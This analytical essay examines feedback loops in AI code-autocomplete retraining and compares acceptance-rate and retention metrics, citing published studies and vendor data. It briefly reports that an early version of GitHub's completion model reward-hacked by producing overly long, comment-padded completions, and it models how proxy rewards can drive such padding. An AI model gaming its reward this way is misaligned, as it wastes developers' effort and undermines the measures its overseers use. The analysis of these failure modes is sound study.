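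PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, whereas a stable model only has to perform better than the others on the data it produced.

One of the paper's examples, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, can be adapted to autocomplete. Suppose a tool predicts that people will accept familiar suggestions with probability 0.5 + θ and unfamiliar ones with probability 0.5 − θ. The predictions influence people, who actually accept familiar suggestions with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ and unfamiliar ones with probability 0.4 − 0.3θ. The stable model has θ = 0.143. It predicts that people will accept 64.3% of familiar suggestions, and they do. The optimal model has θ = 0.25. It predicts 75%, and people accept only 67.5%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because its exaggerated predictions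 make people's behaviour easier to predict. Retraining on the optimal model's log would move θ back towards 0.143.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) calls this second route to a low loss "steering", as opposed to learning. Steering is a reason to be careful with the word "optimal", which refers only to the loss the company chose. If that loss rewards acceptance, the optimal tool might be one that trains people to accept brackets.

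The two models are close together in this example, and Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between them when the loss is well behaved. But that limit can be too loose to be useful. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. In a simple version, θ lies between −1 and 1, every data point equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, where z is the data point. If training starts at θ = 1, the data all equal 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. Retraining moves the model to θ = 0.75, which would improve the loss to −0.28 on those data. But the data then change, and the loss rises to −0.14, which is worse than at the start. Each later round repeats the pattern as the model approaches θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest of any model. Widening the range of θ can make the gap between this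 loss and the lowest one arbitrarily large.

A company in this position would see an improvement every time it tested a new model on the latest log. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because its own data contain no evidence against it. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) analyzes a simpler case. Retraining with a squared loss finds the best model if deployment shifts only the average of the data, but settles on a worse one if deployment also changes their spread. When a unit change in θ moves both the average and the spread by half a unit, the stable model's risk is twice the lowest possible.

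A company can check whether its model is stable by retraining it once and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because the company would have to know how every other model would do on the data that model would produce. Suppose programmers accept few long suggestions because the tool rarely offers any and they have never got used to reading them. The log is then evidence for offering short ones. The company could find out whether programmers would do better with long suggestions only by running a trial of a tool that offers them, for long enough that people adjust.

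### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues consider two versions of a model whose parameters differ by a distance d. They use three quantities to work out how far apart the parameters can be after each version is retrained once.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the model affects the data. If the parameters of two versions of the model are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, measured as the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how strongly the data affect training. When the data move by some amount, the slope of the loss, which training uses to adjust the parameters, changes by at most β times that amount. The strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The more sharply it curves, the less a change in slope can move that point. The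 point moves by at most the change in slope divided by γ.

Together, these mean that the two versions end up at most εβ/γ × d apart. If ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below one, so any two starting models get closer each round and retraining converges to a single stable model. Less than 0.1% of the original gap remains after ten rounds if the factor is 0.5, but if it is 0.9, the gap takes 44 rounds to fall below 1%.

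Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose programmers accept a stock error message when it makes up less than half of the suggestions and always reject it otherwise. A model that copies the latest accepted suggestions would switch between always offering the message and never offering it. In Perdomo and colleagues' version of this example, no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) identifies such sudden jumps in people's response as an especially important cause of instability. Some newer work, including *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), therefore looks for a stable mixture of several models instead of a single stable model.

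The condition is hard to apply to a real autocomplete tool. The loss of a large language model is not strongly convex in its parameters, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of ε for such a product. Retraining can also settle when the condition isn't met. In the credit-scoring simulation that Perdomo and colleagues ran, only the smallest value of ε met it, but retraining settled at other small values too. The earlier example of short and long suggestions also fails the condition, because a small share of short suggestions grows by a factor of nearly 5/3 per round, but the model still ends up offering only short ones. That example has no guarantee of a single stable outcome, however. A model that never offered a short suggestion would also be stable, because its log would contain no short acceptances to learn from.

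Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe results showing that, in theory, a company reaches the same stable model whether it deploys after every small update, somewhat as Cursor does, or collects more data and updates less often. Frequent deployment works well when the model has little influence, while waiting longer between updates works better when it has more. The amount of data does matter. Kabra and Patel proved that if each round uses the same limited number of examples, the model keeps moving randomly around the stable point and never settles on it. Using more examples each time, or penalising large changes more and more heavily, removes this random movement.

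### What retraining recovers

Hardt takes on the case that the condition leaves out, in which the model has a strong influence. Suppose that when a model predicts h(x) for case x, the average outcome is

s(x) + b(x) × h(x).

Here s(x) is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and b(x) is the strength of the model's influence. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video. They watch longer if the video is good, and also if the platform predicts they will, because it then displays the video more prominently.

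Hardt doesn't discuss autocomplete, so the application that follows, including its numbers, goes beyond the paper. Let x be a kind of suggestion and the outcome be whether people accept it. The prediction might raise acceptance because the tool shows high-scoring suggestions sooner, or because people come to trust the kind that it shows most. Retraining with a squared loss sets each new prediction to the average outcome under the old one, so a prediction f becomes s + b × f. It stops changing at

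s(x) / (1 − b(x)).

With s = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the prediction settles at 0.5, and four-fifths of that acceptance is the model's own doing.

If b is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows two ways to prevent this. One is to penalise large predictions during training, which divides every update by 1 + δ, where δ is the strength of the penalty. Retraining then converges as long as b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control any positive influence. The other is to normalise, which means rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round and keeping only their relative sizes. (Real acceptance rates can't exceed 100%, but Hardt proves the same results for models that work with log-odds, which have no upper limit.)

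When b is the same for every x, both methods recover the direction of the stable signal. The predictions may be too high or too low, but they rank the alternatives in the same order as s. Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality. With normalisation, a measure of the angle between the predictions and the signal then shrinks by at least a tenth each round. Predictions that started at a right angle to the signal, meaning they had nothing in common with it, would be within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds and about 1 degree after 44.

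This result counts against the worry that a loop must amplify whatever its first model favoured. But the stable signal is only the part of the outcome that the model doesn't cause. For videos, Hardt takes that part to be quality. For autocomplete measured by acceptance, it would include everything that makes people press Tab whichever model they are using, and much of that may be how easy a suggestion is to accept. The loop would then recover ease of acceptance as reliably as it recovers quality for videos. By the prefix argument, people who read everything would accept the bracket in the `median` example at least as often as the six lines. If they accept it more often, retraining with uniform influence would eventually rank the bracket first, even if the original model had ranked the six lines first.

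### When the influence is uneven

If the model influences some kinds of suggestion more than others, the stable predictions need not keep the order of the stable signal. Suppose long suggestions have the stronger signal, with s = 0.3 and b = 0.2, while short ones have s = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The influence on short suggestions might be greater because people come to accept them on trust but still read the long ones, although nobody has yet shown that they do. Starting from zero, the predicted acceptance rates are:

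| Round | Short suggestions | Long suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.372 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.374 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.375 |

The short suggestions take the lead in the third round and keep it. By the end, the predictions are exactly right, because people accept half of the short suggestions. A company that looked only at the final log would conclude that people prefer short suggestions.

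The early rounds contain the evidence against that conclusion. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to work out b. For short suggestions, the first change is 0.2 and the second is 0.12, so their ratio gives b = 0.6. Subtracting the model's influence gives s = 0.2. The same steps for long suggestions give b = 0.2 and s = 0.3, so the company could rank suggestions by s after only two rounds of retraining. This works only if s and b stay constant during those rounds, and random variation in the log would make the estimates less accurate.

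A penalty on large predictions can also restore the correct ranking. With a penalty of strength δ, the predictions settle at s / (1 + δ − b), and long suggestions rank higher once δ exceeds 0.4. At δ = 0.5, long suggestions settle at 0.231 and short ones at 0.222. Both figures are well below the true acceptance rates, so the penalty would help with ranking suggestions but not with deciding whether one is worth showing. Normalising wouldn't help here, because if both kinds were equally common, short suggestions would end up with a score more than twice as high.

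Hardt's results also require every kind of suggestion to keep appearing in the log with its outcome, and a filter can prevent that. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied lending, where a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. They proved that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far as possible from the right answer in a single round, even if the model doesn't influence people's behaviour.

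Their proof applies directly to autocomplete. In a simple example, people would accept every suggestion, and 90% of suggestions are long. The model has one adjustable number, which raises the score of short suggestions and lowers that of long ones by the same amount. With complete data, the best setting is zero. But if the model starts out scoring short suggestions even slightly higher, and the tool hides everything with a below-average score, the log will contain only short suggestions, all of them accepted. Retraining then pushes the number to its maximum, and the model assigns a near-certain chance of rejection to the long suggestions that the tool no longer shows.

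A more flexible model would be less extreme, because it could score the two kinds separately and would learn nothing new about the hidden kind. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst plausible outcome for the hidden cases, and in a lending simulation this did almost as well as knowing every outcome. An autocomplete company has an easier remedy than a lender, because it can collect some data with its filter switched off, as JetBrains does.

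### When preferences move too

Hardt allows the model to influence each outcome, but the rule linking the two is normally fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences change as well in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Each new model trains on the outputs that users chose, possibly mixed with reference data, as in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. Users' preferences then move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

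Without reference data, any output can become the end point. If a model produces only that output and its users' preferences match it, retraining leaves the model unchanged. Wei and colleagues also proved that a system that starts close enough to such a state will converge to it, so two otherwise identical tools could settle on different suggestions because they started in different places. The paper describes this as lock-in for whichever output has an initial advantage, but the proof requires that output to already make up more than three-quarters of what the model produces, and preferences to already be almost perfectly aligned with it. If two outputs share the features that people care about, both can survive.

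With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point from any start. The proof is again much narrower than this suggests, because it applies only when the share of user-selected data is within a limit. That limit is never more than a sixth, and it falls very quickly as people become choosier. With the settings in Wei and colleagues' experiments, it would be less than one part in ten billion. The experiments used a share of 10% and the model stayed balanced, so the conclusion seems to hold far beyond what the proof covers.

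The main experiments again used an image generator trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 pictures, a formula based on an image classifier stood in for users and selected 5,000, and the generator trained further on the selection. When the simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cats became dominant when the users began with a preference for cats. When reference data made up half of the training data, the share of aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed close to their original shares whichever preference the users began with.

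Wei and colleagues repeated the test with text, using GPT-2-small, an early language model, and news stories on four topics. If the simulated users initially preferred sport, it made up over 90% of the output by the tenth round. If they preferred science and technology, that topic dominated instead. The text results were less tidy than those for images. Even when GPT-2 trained only on an equal mix of topics, it didn't reproduce that mix, and each topic's share of the output fluctuated between rounds.

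These experiments are less informative about changing preferences than the theory is, because in the main runs preferences moved by only 1% of the gap per round, and most of the original preference remained at the end. When the researchers raised this to 30%, lock-in slowed. The users' tastes quickly moved towards the generator's output, which was still varied, and this weakened their preference for aeroplanes. The preference strengthened again once aeroplanes became common enough. People who adapt to a tool may therefore delay its decline.

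The generator also changed much more slowly than the mathematics predicts. At the main setting, a clear picture of an aeroplane was nearly 150 times as likely to be chosen as a clear picture of anything else. A model that fitted its training data exactly would have produced about 94% aeroplanes after one round. With a milder preference of under three to one, the exact formula gives over 90% aeroplanes within five rounds, yet the classes were still close to balanced after 20 rounds. Even this milder preference is stronger than the five-to-three preference for short suggestions over long ones in the earlier example, so a real model might take far more than ten rounds to drift as far as that example suggests.

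This first test had other limits. Formulas stood in for users, the outputs fell into at most ten classes, and most settings were run only once. Wei and colleagues repeated one setting three times with a second image generator, and the share of aeroplanes after ten rounds varied only between 58% and 59%.

They also tried choosing the reference data to protect particular classes. When half the training data was reference data taken evenly from all ten classes, the four classes they wanted to keep above 8% fell to between 6% and 8%. They then reduced the reference data to a third but filled it almost entirely with those four classes, which all stayed above 8%. A small amount of reference data chosen for particular classes can apparently protect them better than a larger general sample. Microsoft did something similar for Copilot when it added rewritten long suggestions to its training data.

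### What a degenerate fixed point requires

An autocomplete loop settles on suggestions that people accept easily but gain little from only if several conditions hold at once. The first two rows below cover whether the loop settles at all, and the rest cover what it settles on.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The same model always produces the same kind of log | New libraries, new users, users who change their habits |
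| People respond gradually, or training damps their response | People who suddenly tire of a suggestion and reject it |
| At the same cursor position, people accept easy suggestions more often | People who overlook very short suggestions or accept long ones to edit them |
| The easy suggestions save little work | Long, routine code that is easy to accept and slow to type |
| Acceptance alone decides what training reinforces | Rewards for size, quality or time saved |
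| Accepted suggestions dominate the training data | Fresh code written by people, or examples chosen to restore variety |
| The loop runs for many rounds without a restart | A new base model |

The first assumption, built into the basic theory, is that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it. But programmers remember earlier models, and their code also changes for reasons unrelated to autocomplete.

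In Hardt's analysis, a shift from Java to Python makes no difference as long as both still appear in the log, because a flexible model fits each case separately. A change in s or b does matter, such as a new library that makes the old suggestions wrong, or an influx of beginners who accept more on trust. If s and b keep changing but b stays small enough, the effect of the starting model still fades, but the point that retraining moves toward keeps changing. A regular cycle, such as a new class of students every autumn, would produce a regular cycle in the model. Irregular changes might leave it with no fixed point to reach.

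Fresh data have a more predictable effect. Hardt analyzes a language model that trains on a mixture of real text and its own output. If a tenth of the data is fresh each round, the model's distance from the real text shrinks by a tenth per round, leaving about a third of it after ten rounds. If the company instead keeps all its old data and a tenth of each addition is fresh, progress is extremely slow, and multiplying the number of rounds by a thousand only about halves the distance. In both cases the model eventually returns to the real text, which it would not do if people were selecting the outputs by accepting them.

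Restarts can interrupt the drift before it gets far. Companies replace their base models as better ones appear, and each replacement can bring back suggestions that the old loop had nearly eliminated. In the earlier example, if a company restarted from the original model after every fourth round, short suggestions would never make up more than 46% of those it offered. Restarting helps less if the new base model was trained on code that contains the old model's accepted suggestions.

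Changing the reward, by contrast, needn't stop the loop from settling. A model rewarded for the size of its suggestions as well as their acceptance, like Cursor's, could settle just as firmly on longer ones. Whether this would help programmers depends on how closely the new reward tracks the work they save, since retraining will favour whatever scores well.

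## Retained characters and other measures added to acceptance rate

In *The road to better completions* (October 2025), GitHub explained why it had changed its goal for Copilot. It had optimised the original version for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Developers also told GitHub that the results didn't match their needs. It then began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, meaning the amount of suggested text people accept and leave in the file.

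GitHub's new Copilot model had 20% more retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. GitHub kept acceptance rate as one of several measures in its randomised tests, along with how often Copilot shows a completion and how quickly the text starts to arrive. Before those tests, GitHub runs the completed code, has a second language model score the completions, and asks its own developers to try them.

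If GitHub counted retained characters per suggestion shown, most of the 20% increase came from the 12% higher acceptance rate. The text retained from each accepted suggestion would have risen by only 7%, because 1.20/1.12 is 1.07. If GitHub counted retained characters per user, even that 7% might have come from showing more suggestions, since the new model also had 35% lower latency. The post gives no formula or suggestion lengths, so its figures don't show that suggestions became longer.

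The post is good evidence that a major vendor came to see acceptance as a faulty goal. It describes acceptance as a biased target and warns of what focusing on it "could" do, but it does not report that retraining reached a fixed point, that suggestions became shorter from one model to the next, or that GitHub trained those models on accepted suggestions. It therefore leaves open whether Copilot's suggestions ever drifted.

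GitHub's reinforcement learning rewarded completions for being valid, relevant and helpful, though an early version produced overly long completions full of comments. The post does not describe retained characters as a training reward.

### Two tools and one small log

Suppose two tools each show ten suggestions. Tool A's suggestions are 8 characters long, and the programmer accepts five and keeps them all. Tool B's are 60 characters long. The programmer accepts three, which adds 180 characters, and later deletes 30 of those.

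Some measures require further assumptions. Suppose each programmer ends up with 400 characters of code, having typed by hand, without mistakes, all the characters that didn't come from the tool. Suppose also that each tool had 100 opportunities to make a suggestion.

| Measure | Formula | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted suggestions / suggestions shown | 50% | 30% |
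| Retained characters per suggestion shown | accepted characters still in the file / suggestions shown | 4 | 15 |
| Retained share | accepted characters still in the file / accepted characters | 100% | 83% |
| Strong acceptance rate | accepted suggestions kept mostly intact / suggestions shown | 50% | 20% or 30% |
| Ratio of completed code | characters inserted by completion / all characters written | 10% | 42% |
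| Characters per opportunity | accepted characters / opportunities | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Tool B has more retained characters per suggestion shown, even though tool A has a higher acceptance rate. B would lose this lead only if the programmer deleted at least 140 of its 180 accepted characters.

A measure that counts characters can still favor short suggestions. The retained share has characters in both its numerator and its denominator, so the size of the suggestions cancels out and A again scores higher. A company that reported only this share could improve it by suggesting only brackets.

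The two tools' suggestions have the same lengths and acceptance rates as the short and long suggestions in the earlier retraining example, where each round multiplied the ratio of short to long suggestions by 5/3. If the company instead weighted each accepted suggestion by its retained characters, each round would divide that ratio by 15/4. A model that started with 95% short suggestions would produce about 9% short suggestions after four rounds. The new measure would reverse the drift, but repeated retraining could just as easily push the model to the opposite extreme, where nearly all suggestions are long.

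### Suggestions that people take back

The strong acceptance rate is a measure from Red Hat and IBM, which built Ansible Lightspeed. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* counts a suggestion as strongly accepted only if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it, and leaves its critical parts unchanged. In Ansible, the main critical part is the module name, which determines what action the code performs.

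The analysis covered 62,099 suggestions made to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day. They initially accepted 40,938 of the suggestions, or 65.9%.

| What users did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left the suggestion unedited | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half and kept the module name | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half but changed the module name | 306 | 0.7% |
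| Edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted the suggestion | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Only the first two rows count as strong acceptances, and they make up 30,483 suggestions, or 49.1% of those shown. Deletions account for 71% of the suggestions lost under the stricter count, so the condition about editing half the text matters much less. The researchers suggest that some users found the grey text hard to review and accepted it to get a better look, while others were trying out different prompts.

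The measure therefore resolves the ambiguity of what a Tab press means, but it still doesn't account for the size of a suggestion. This mattered less for Lightspeed, which made six-line suggestions, than it would for a tool that could suggest single characters.

The condition about critical parts can also reject good suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions. In 346 of these, they replaced the full name with its shorter form, often leaving the rest almost untouched. These suggestions were right, but the users preferred the short name.

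In the two-tool example, B's strong acceptance rate depends on which suggestions the 30 deleted characters came from. If the programmer deleted all 30 from one suggestion, half of it is gone, and only two of the ten suggestions count. If the programmer deleted ten from each of the three accepted suggestions, all three count. The amount of retained text is the same in both cases.

### The share of code that completion writes

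JetBrains' ratio of completed code increases with the length of accepted suggestions, and it falls when a tool shows no suggestion and leaves more for the programmer to type. This allowed JetBrains to see a possible drawback of filters that raised its acceptance rate.

The ratio of completed code and the acceptance rate can move in opposite directions, even when a company switches to a much larger model. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared JetBrains' cloud completion with its local completion, which runs a model about 40 times smaller on the user's own computer. For the programming language Go, the cloud version had a higher ratio of completed code (46% against 37%) but a lower acceptance rate (38% against 42%). For Java, the ratio was 49% against 42%, and both versions had an acceptance rate of 34%. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, so differences between the groups may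 explain part of the gap.

JetBrains' ratio also counts text from the editor's older built-in completion, such as a method name chosen from a menu. If a grey suggestion replaces a menu choice of the same length, the ratio stays the same. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how much typing all completion replaces than of what the language model adds.

Google has published a similar share along with its acceptance rates. In *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) gave separate figures for single-line suggestions, from more than 10,000 Google developers, and for multi-line suggestions, from more than 5,000.

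| | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 34% |
| Characters per accepted suggestion | 21 | 73 |
| Accepted characters per suggestion shown (calculated) | 5 | 25 |
| Share of all code added | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Multi-line suggestions yielded almost five times as much accepted text per suggestion shown as single-line ones, but they accounted for less than a quarter as much of the code, probably because Google showed them far less often. If both groups of developers wrote similar amounts of code, the figures imply that they saw about 20 single-line suggestions for every multi-line one. The share of all code reflects this difference in frequency, which is lost when accepted text is measured per suggestion shown.

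Google also measured the time between one build or test and the next, a measure closer to the programmer's goal. It was 6% shorter for developers with single-line completion than for a control group, at a 90% confidence level. This is still a proxy, since programmers can run tests more often without finishing sooner, but accepting more text doesn't automatically shorten it.

By 2024, Google's reported share had reached 50%. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, define it as

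accepted characters / (accepted characters + manually typed characters).

The denominator leaves out pasted text. Dunay and colleagues at Meta use another formula, dividing accepted characters by the characters the user typed, and call the result the percentage of keystrokes saved.

Suppose that in one session a programmer accepts 200 characters, types 200 and pastes 100. Google's formula gives 50%, or 40% if the pasted text is included. Meta's formula gives 100%. If the programmer then deletes half of the accepted text, completion has supplied 100 of the 400 characters that remain, or 25%.

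Meta's figure rose from 9% to 17% after the company introduced multi-line suggestions and then a better model. The rise is meaningful because Meta used the same formula throughout. The 17% would be about 14.5% by Google's formula. Meta's earlier *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported that 8% of the code its users typed came from suggestions, when the tool offered only single lines.

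Dunay and colleagues also found a case where the acceptance rate alone would have been misleading. After they made the model faster, the tool showed 26% more suggestions and engineers accepted 17% more, but the acceptance rate fell slightly. They suspected that the extra suggestions appeared at less promising moments, such as one keystroke after the engineer had rejected the previous suggestion. A company that looked only at the rate might have undone the improvement. Counting accepted suggestions or characters captures the gain, but not how much the extra interruptions disrupted engineers.

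The acceptance rates at Google and Meta aren't directly comparable with ordinary acceptance rates, because both companies count only suggestions that stay on screen for more than 750 milliseconds. If a tool shows 100 suggestions, 40 disappear sooner than that and the programmer accepts 20 of the other 60, the ordinary rate is 20% and the adjusted rate is 33%. The adjustment excludes suggestions that people probably had no time to read, but also some that they immediately saw were wrong.

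### Chances that the tool missed

Codeium's *The Golden Metrics*, which now stands on the website of the coding agent Devin, proposes characters per opportunity as the main measure for comparing autocomplete tools. An opportunity is any action in the editor, such as typing or deleting a character, after which the tool could make a suggestion. The formula multiplies five factors:

attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token.

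The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion. The feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the screen. Multiplying these two rates by the acceptance rate and the average number of characters per acceptance gives accepted characters per opportunity, because the other terms cancel. If tool B tried at 50 of its 100 opportunities and showed ten suggestions, its attempt rate was 50% and its feedback rate 20%. With an acceptance rate of 30% and 60 characters per acceptance, it produced 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8 accepted characters per opportunity.

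This measure corrects the two main faults of the acceptance rate. Shortening suggestions lowers the number of characters per acceptance, and hiding them lowers the attempt or feedback rate.

Codeium used this measure to judge a new model with 60% more parameters. In a randomised test, the model raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points, which on its own would have favoured releasing it. But the model was slower on the same hardware, so more programmers had moved on before its suggestions arrived, and this loss outweighed the gain in acceptance. Codeium decided to speed up the model to keep the gain.

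A tool could also raise its acceptance rate by never offering suggestions in the middle of a line, where people are less likely to accept them. These made up about a third of Codeium's opportunities and delivered 0.30 characters each, compared with 1.78 at the end of a line. Without them, Codeium would lose about 0.1 of its 1.27 characters per opportunity.

Codeium argues that companies cannot game this measure, but the result depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. The averages that Ziegler and colleagues published for Copilot in 2022 work out at 25,870 accepted characters over 13,085 opportunities, or about 2.0 per opportunity. That is well above Codeium's 1.27, which Codeium believed was the highest score. But GitHub counted an opportunity only when a completion was appropriate under its rules, whereas Codeium counted every edit. A company can safely use the measure to compare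 its own models if it keeps the definition fixed, but comparisons between companies are much less reliable.

The formula also omits retention, so tool B would still score 1.8 if the programmer deleted everything it had written. Codeium accounts for retention with a second measure, the percentage of code written, which attributes each character in newly committed code to an accepted suggestion or another source. The figure for its users was 44.6%. If every opportunity were one typed character and nobody deleted anything, 1.27 characters per opportunity would imply 56%. The difference reflects deletions, edits and text from other sources, among other things.

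Codeium still recommends monitoring the acceptance rate. It argues that people enjoy pressing Tab and judge a tool partly by how often they can do it. It would accept a small drop in characters per opportunity for a large rise in the acceptance rate.

In *NES*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group use a simpler correction for length. They multiply the acceptance rate by the average number of lines per accepted suggestion (1.84) and call the result an equivalent acceptance rate. They report 43.4% for code edits, which implies that developers accepted about 23.6% of the suggested edits. The product gives credit for longer suggestions, but it is not a rate, because it can exceed 100%. A tool whose six-line suggestions people accepted 30% of the time would score 180%. Chen and colleagues also apply the multiplier to suggestions about where to edit next, although accepting one of those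 only moves the cursor.

### Choices inside a retention measure

Whether accepted text counts as retained depends on how long a company chooses to wait before checking the file. Ziegler and colleagues checked accepted suggestions at four intervals after acceptance. The figures below are averages across users, so they differ slightly from shares calculated from the totals.

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
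|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

A programmer who accepts a suggestion in order to judge it may still be reading it 30 seconds later. A longer wait catches more of these cases, but it also catches changes unrelated to the suggestion's quality, such as renaming a variable throughout the file. Ziegler and colleagues note that accepted text eventually becomes part of the code. The share that was mostly unchanged fell by only one percentage point between five and ten minutes, so five minutes seems long enough to catch most early rewriting, though it is far too short to catch a bug that someone finds the next day.

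The company also has to decide how to match edited text with the original. Suppose the tool suggests `total = total + price`, and the programmer keeps the calculation but renames the variable, giving `sum = sum + price`. An exact comparison counts the suggestion as lost. Ziegler and colleagues' looser measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. A suggestion is "mostly unchanged" if this distance is less than 33%. The new name requires ten changes to a 21-character line, or 48%, so the suggestion fails that test too. It would pass with a limit of 50%, and a measure based on matching characters would count 11 of its 21 characters as kept.

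Lightspeed's analysis used a different method, a Python tool that finds the longest matching stretch of text and then looks for more matches on either side. The results tend to fit how people see changes, but the tool doesn't always find the smallest set of edits. Two companies that both set a limit of 50% could therefore classify the same suggestion differently.

The denominator matters at least as much. Dividing by accepted characters favors short suggestions again, as the two-tool example showed. Dividing by suggestions shown rewards longer suggestions but ignores moments when the tool showed nothing. Dividing by opportunities includes those moments, as long as the company doesn't change what it counts as an opportunity.

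In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft measures the average number of characters each user accepts and doesn't revert, checking after 30 seconds and again after five minutes. This average reflects how often the tool makes suggestions, how often people accept them and how much they keep. It also depends on how much code people write, so it works best in a randomised test, where both groups should write about the same amount.

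A few very active people can distort such an average. Over four weeks in 2022, the median user in Ziegler and colleagues' data accepted 14,662 characters from Copilot, while the heaviest user accepted 320,080, about 22 times as many. Microsoft limits this distortion by counting at most 35,000 characters per user in each test, but the measure then misses any gain or loss above that limit among the people who use completion most.

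When deciding on a release, Microsoft considers this measure alongside shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, delays, and whether people come back to the tool on another day. When it tested the current Copilot model with its new editor settings, retained characters were 3.3% lower after 30 seconds and 2.4% lower after five minutes, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error at 30 seconds ranged from a loss of almost 9% to a gain of about 2%. Microsoft released the model, which showed suggestions 11% faster. Users also dismissed about 10% fewer suggestions, although that fall was no longer significant after a correction for the number of measures tested.

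## How retention measures fail in their turn

Weighting accepted suggestions by how much text people keep can push a model towards long suggestions even faster than training on acceptance pushed it towards short ones. In the earlier retraining example, a short suggestion yields an average of 4 accepted characters each time the tool shows it, and a long one yields 18. If programmers keep everything they accept, each round of training with these weights multiplies the ratio of long to short suggestions by 4.5. If 10% of the model's suggestions are long at the start, about 33% are long after one round.

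| Rounds of retraining | Long suggestions | Acceptance rate | Retained characters per suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 48% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 8.7 |
| 2 | 69% | 36% | 13.7 |
| 3 | 91% | 32% | 16.7 |

Selecting on acceptance alone needed nine rounds to move short suggestions this far.

This drift probably helps programmers, because the longer suggestions contain more code they want. It becomes harmful when the extra length adds nothing. Suppose the model can complete the `median` function with six lines totaling 180 characters, which programmers accept 30% of the time. It can also write the same six lines with 120 characters of needless comments, which they accept 25% of the time because there is more to read. The plain version averages 54 retained characters per showing, and the commented version averages 75. If the commented version starts at 10% of the suggestions,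 it reaches 75% after ten rounds. Retained characters rise by about a quarter, but programmers accept the function less often and spend longer reading it.

GitHub ran into a similar problem when it trained its 2025 completion model. In an early version of the reinforcement learning, the model favoured longer completions and added too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The team then added penalties for unnecessary commentary. GitHub describes its rewards as covering quality, relevance and helpfulness, and doesn't say that they counted retained characters. The case is therefore not direct evidence about that measure, but it shows that a reward meant to capture usefulness can produce padding.

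### Code that survives for other reasons

Text can stay in a file for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Boilerplate, such as the standard opening of a configuration file, often stays because nobody has a reason to change it. Several studies from 2026 show how much the survival of code depends on such circumstances. They follow code in public projects for months or years, and most of the AI code they follow comes from coding agents, which carry out whole tasks. A project's history usually doesn't show which code came from accepted completions, so these studies are only indirect evidence about autocomplete.

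Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, traced 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. About a quarter of the lines were deleted with their whole file or in bulk, usually because of a decision about a feature rather than about the line. About a fifth changed in small local edits. Using only information available when a line was written, Gurov's models correctly predicted which of two lines in a project would be locally edited sooner 71% of the time. For bulk deletions, they were right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small edits therefore seem to carry more information about the line itself, and a company that learns from retention would do well to separate them from bulk deletions.

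Retention can also depend more on the surrounding file than on the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. They also tried to predict whether anyone would modify a file again after an agent had changed it. A model that used only the file's size and recent changes ranked a file that was modified again above one that wasn't 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the best models that used the code itself.

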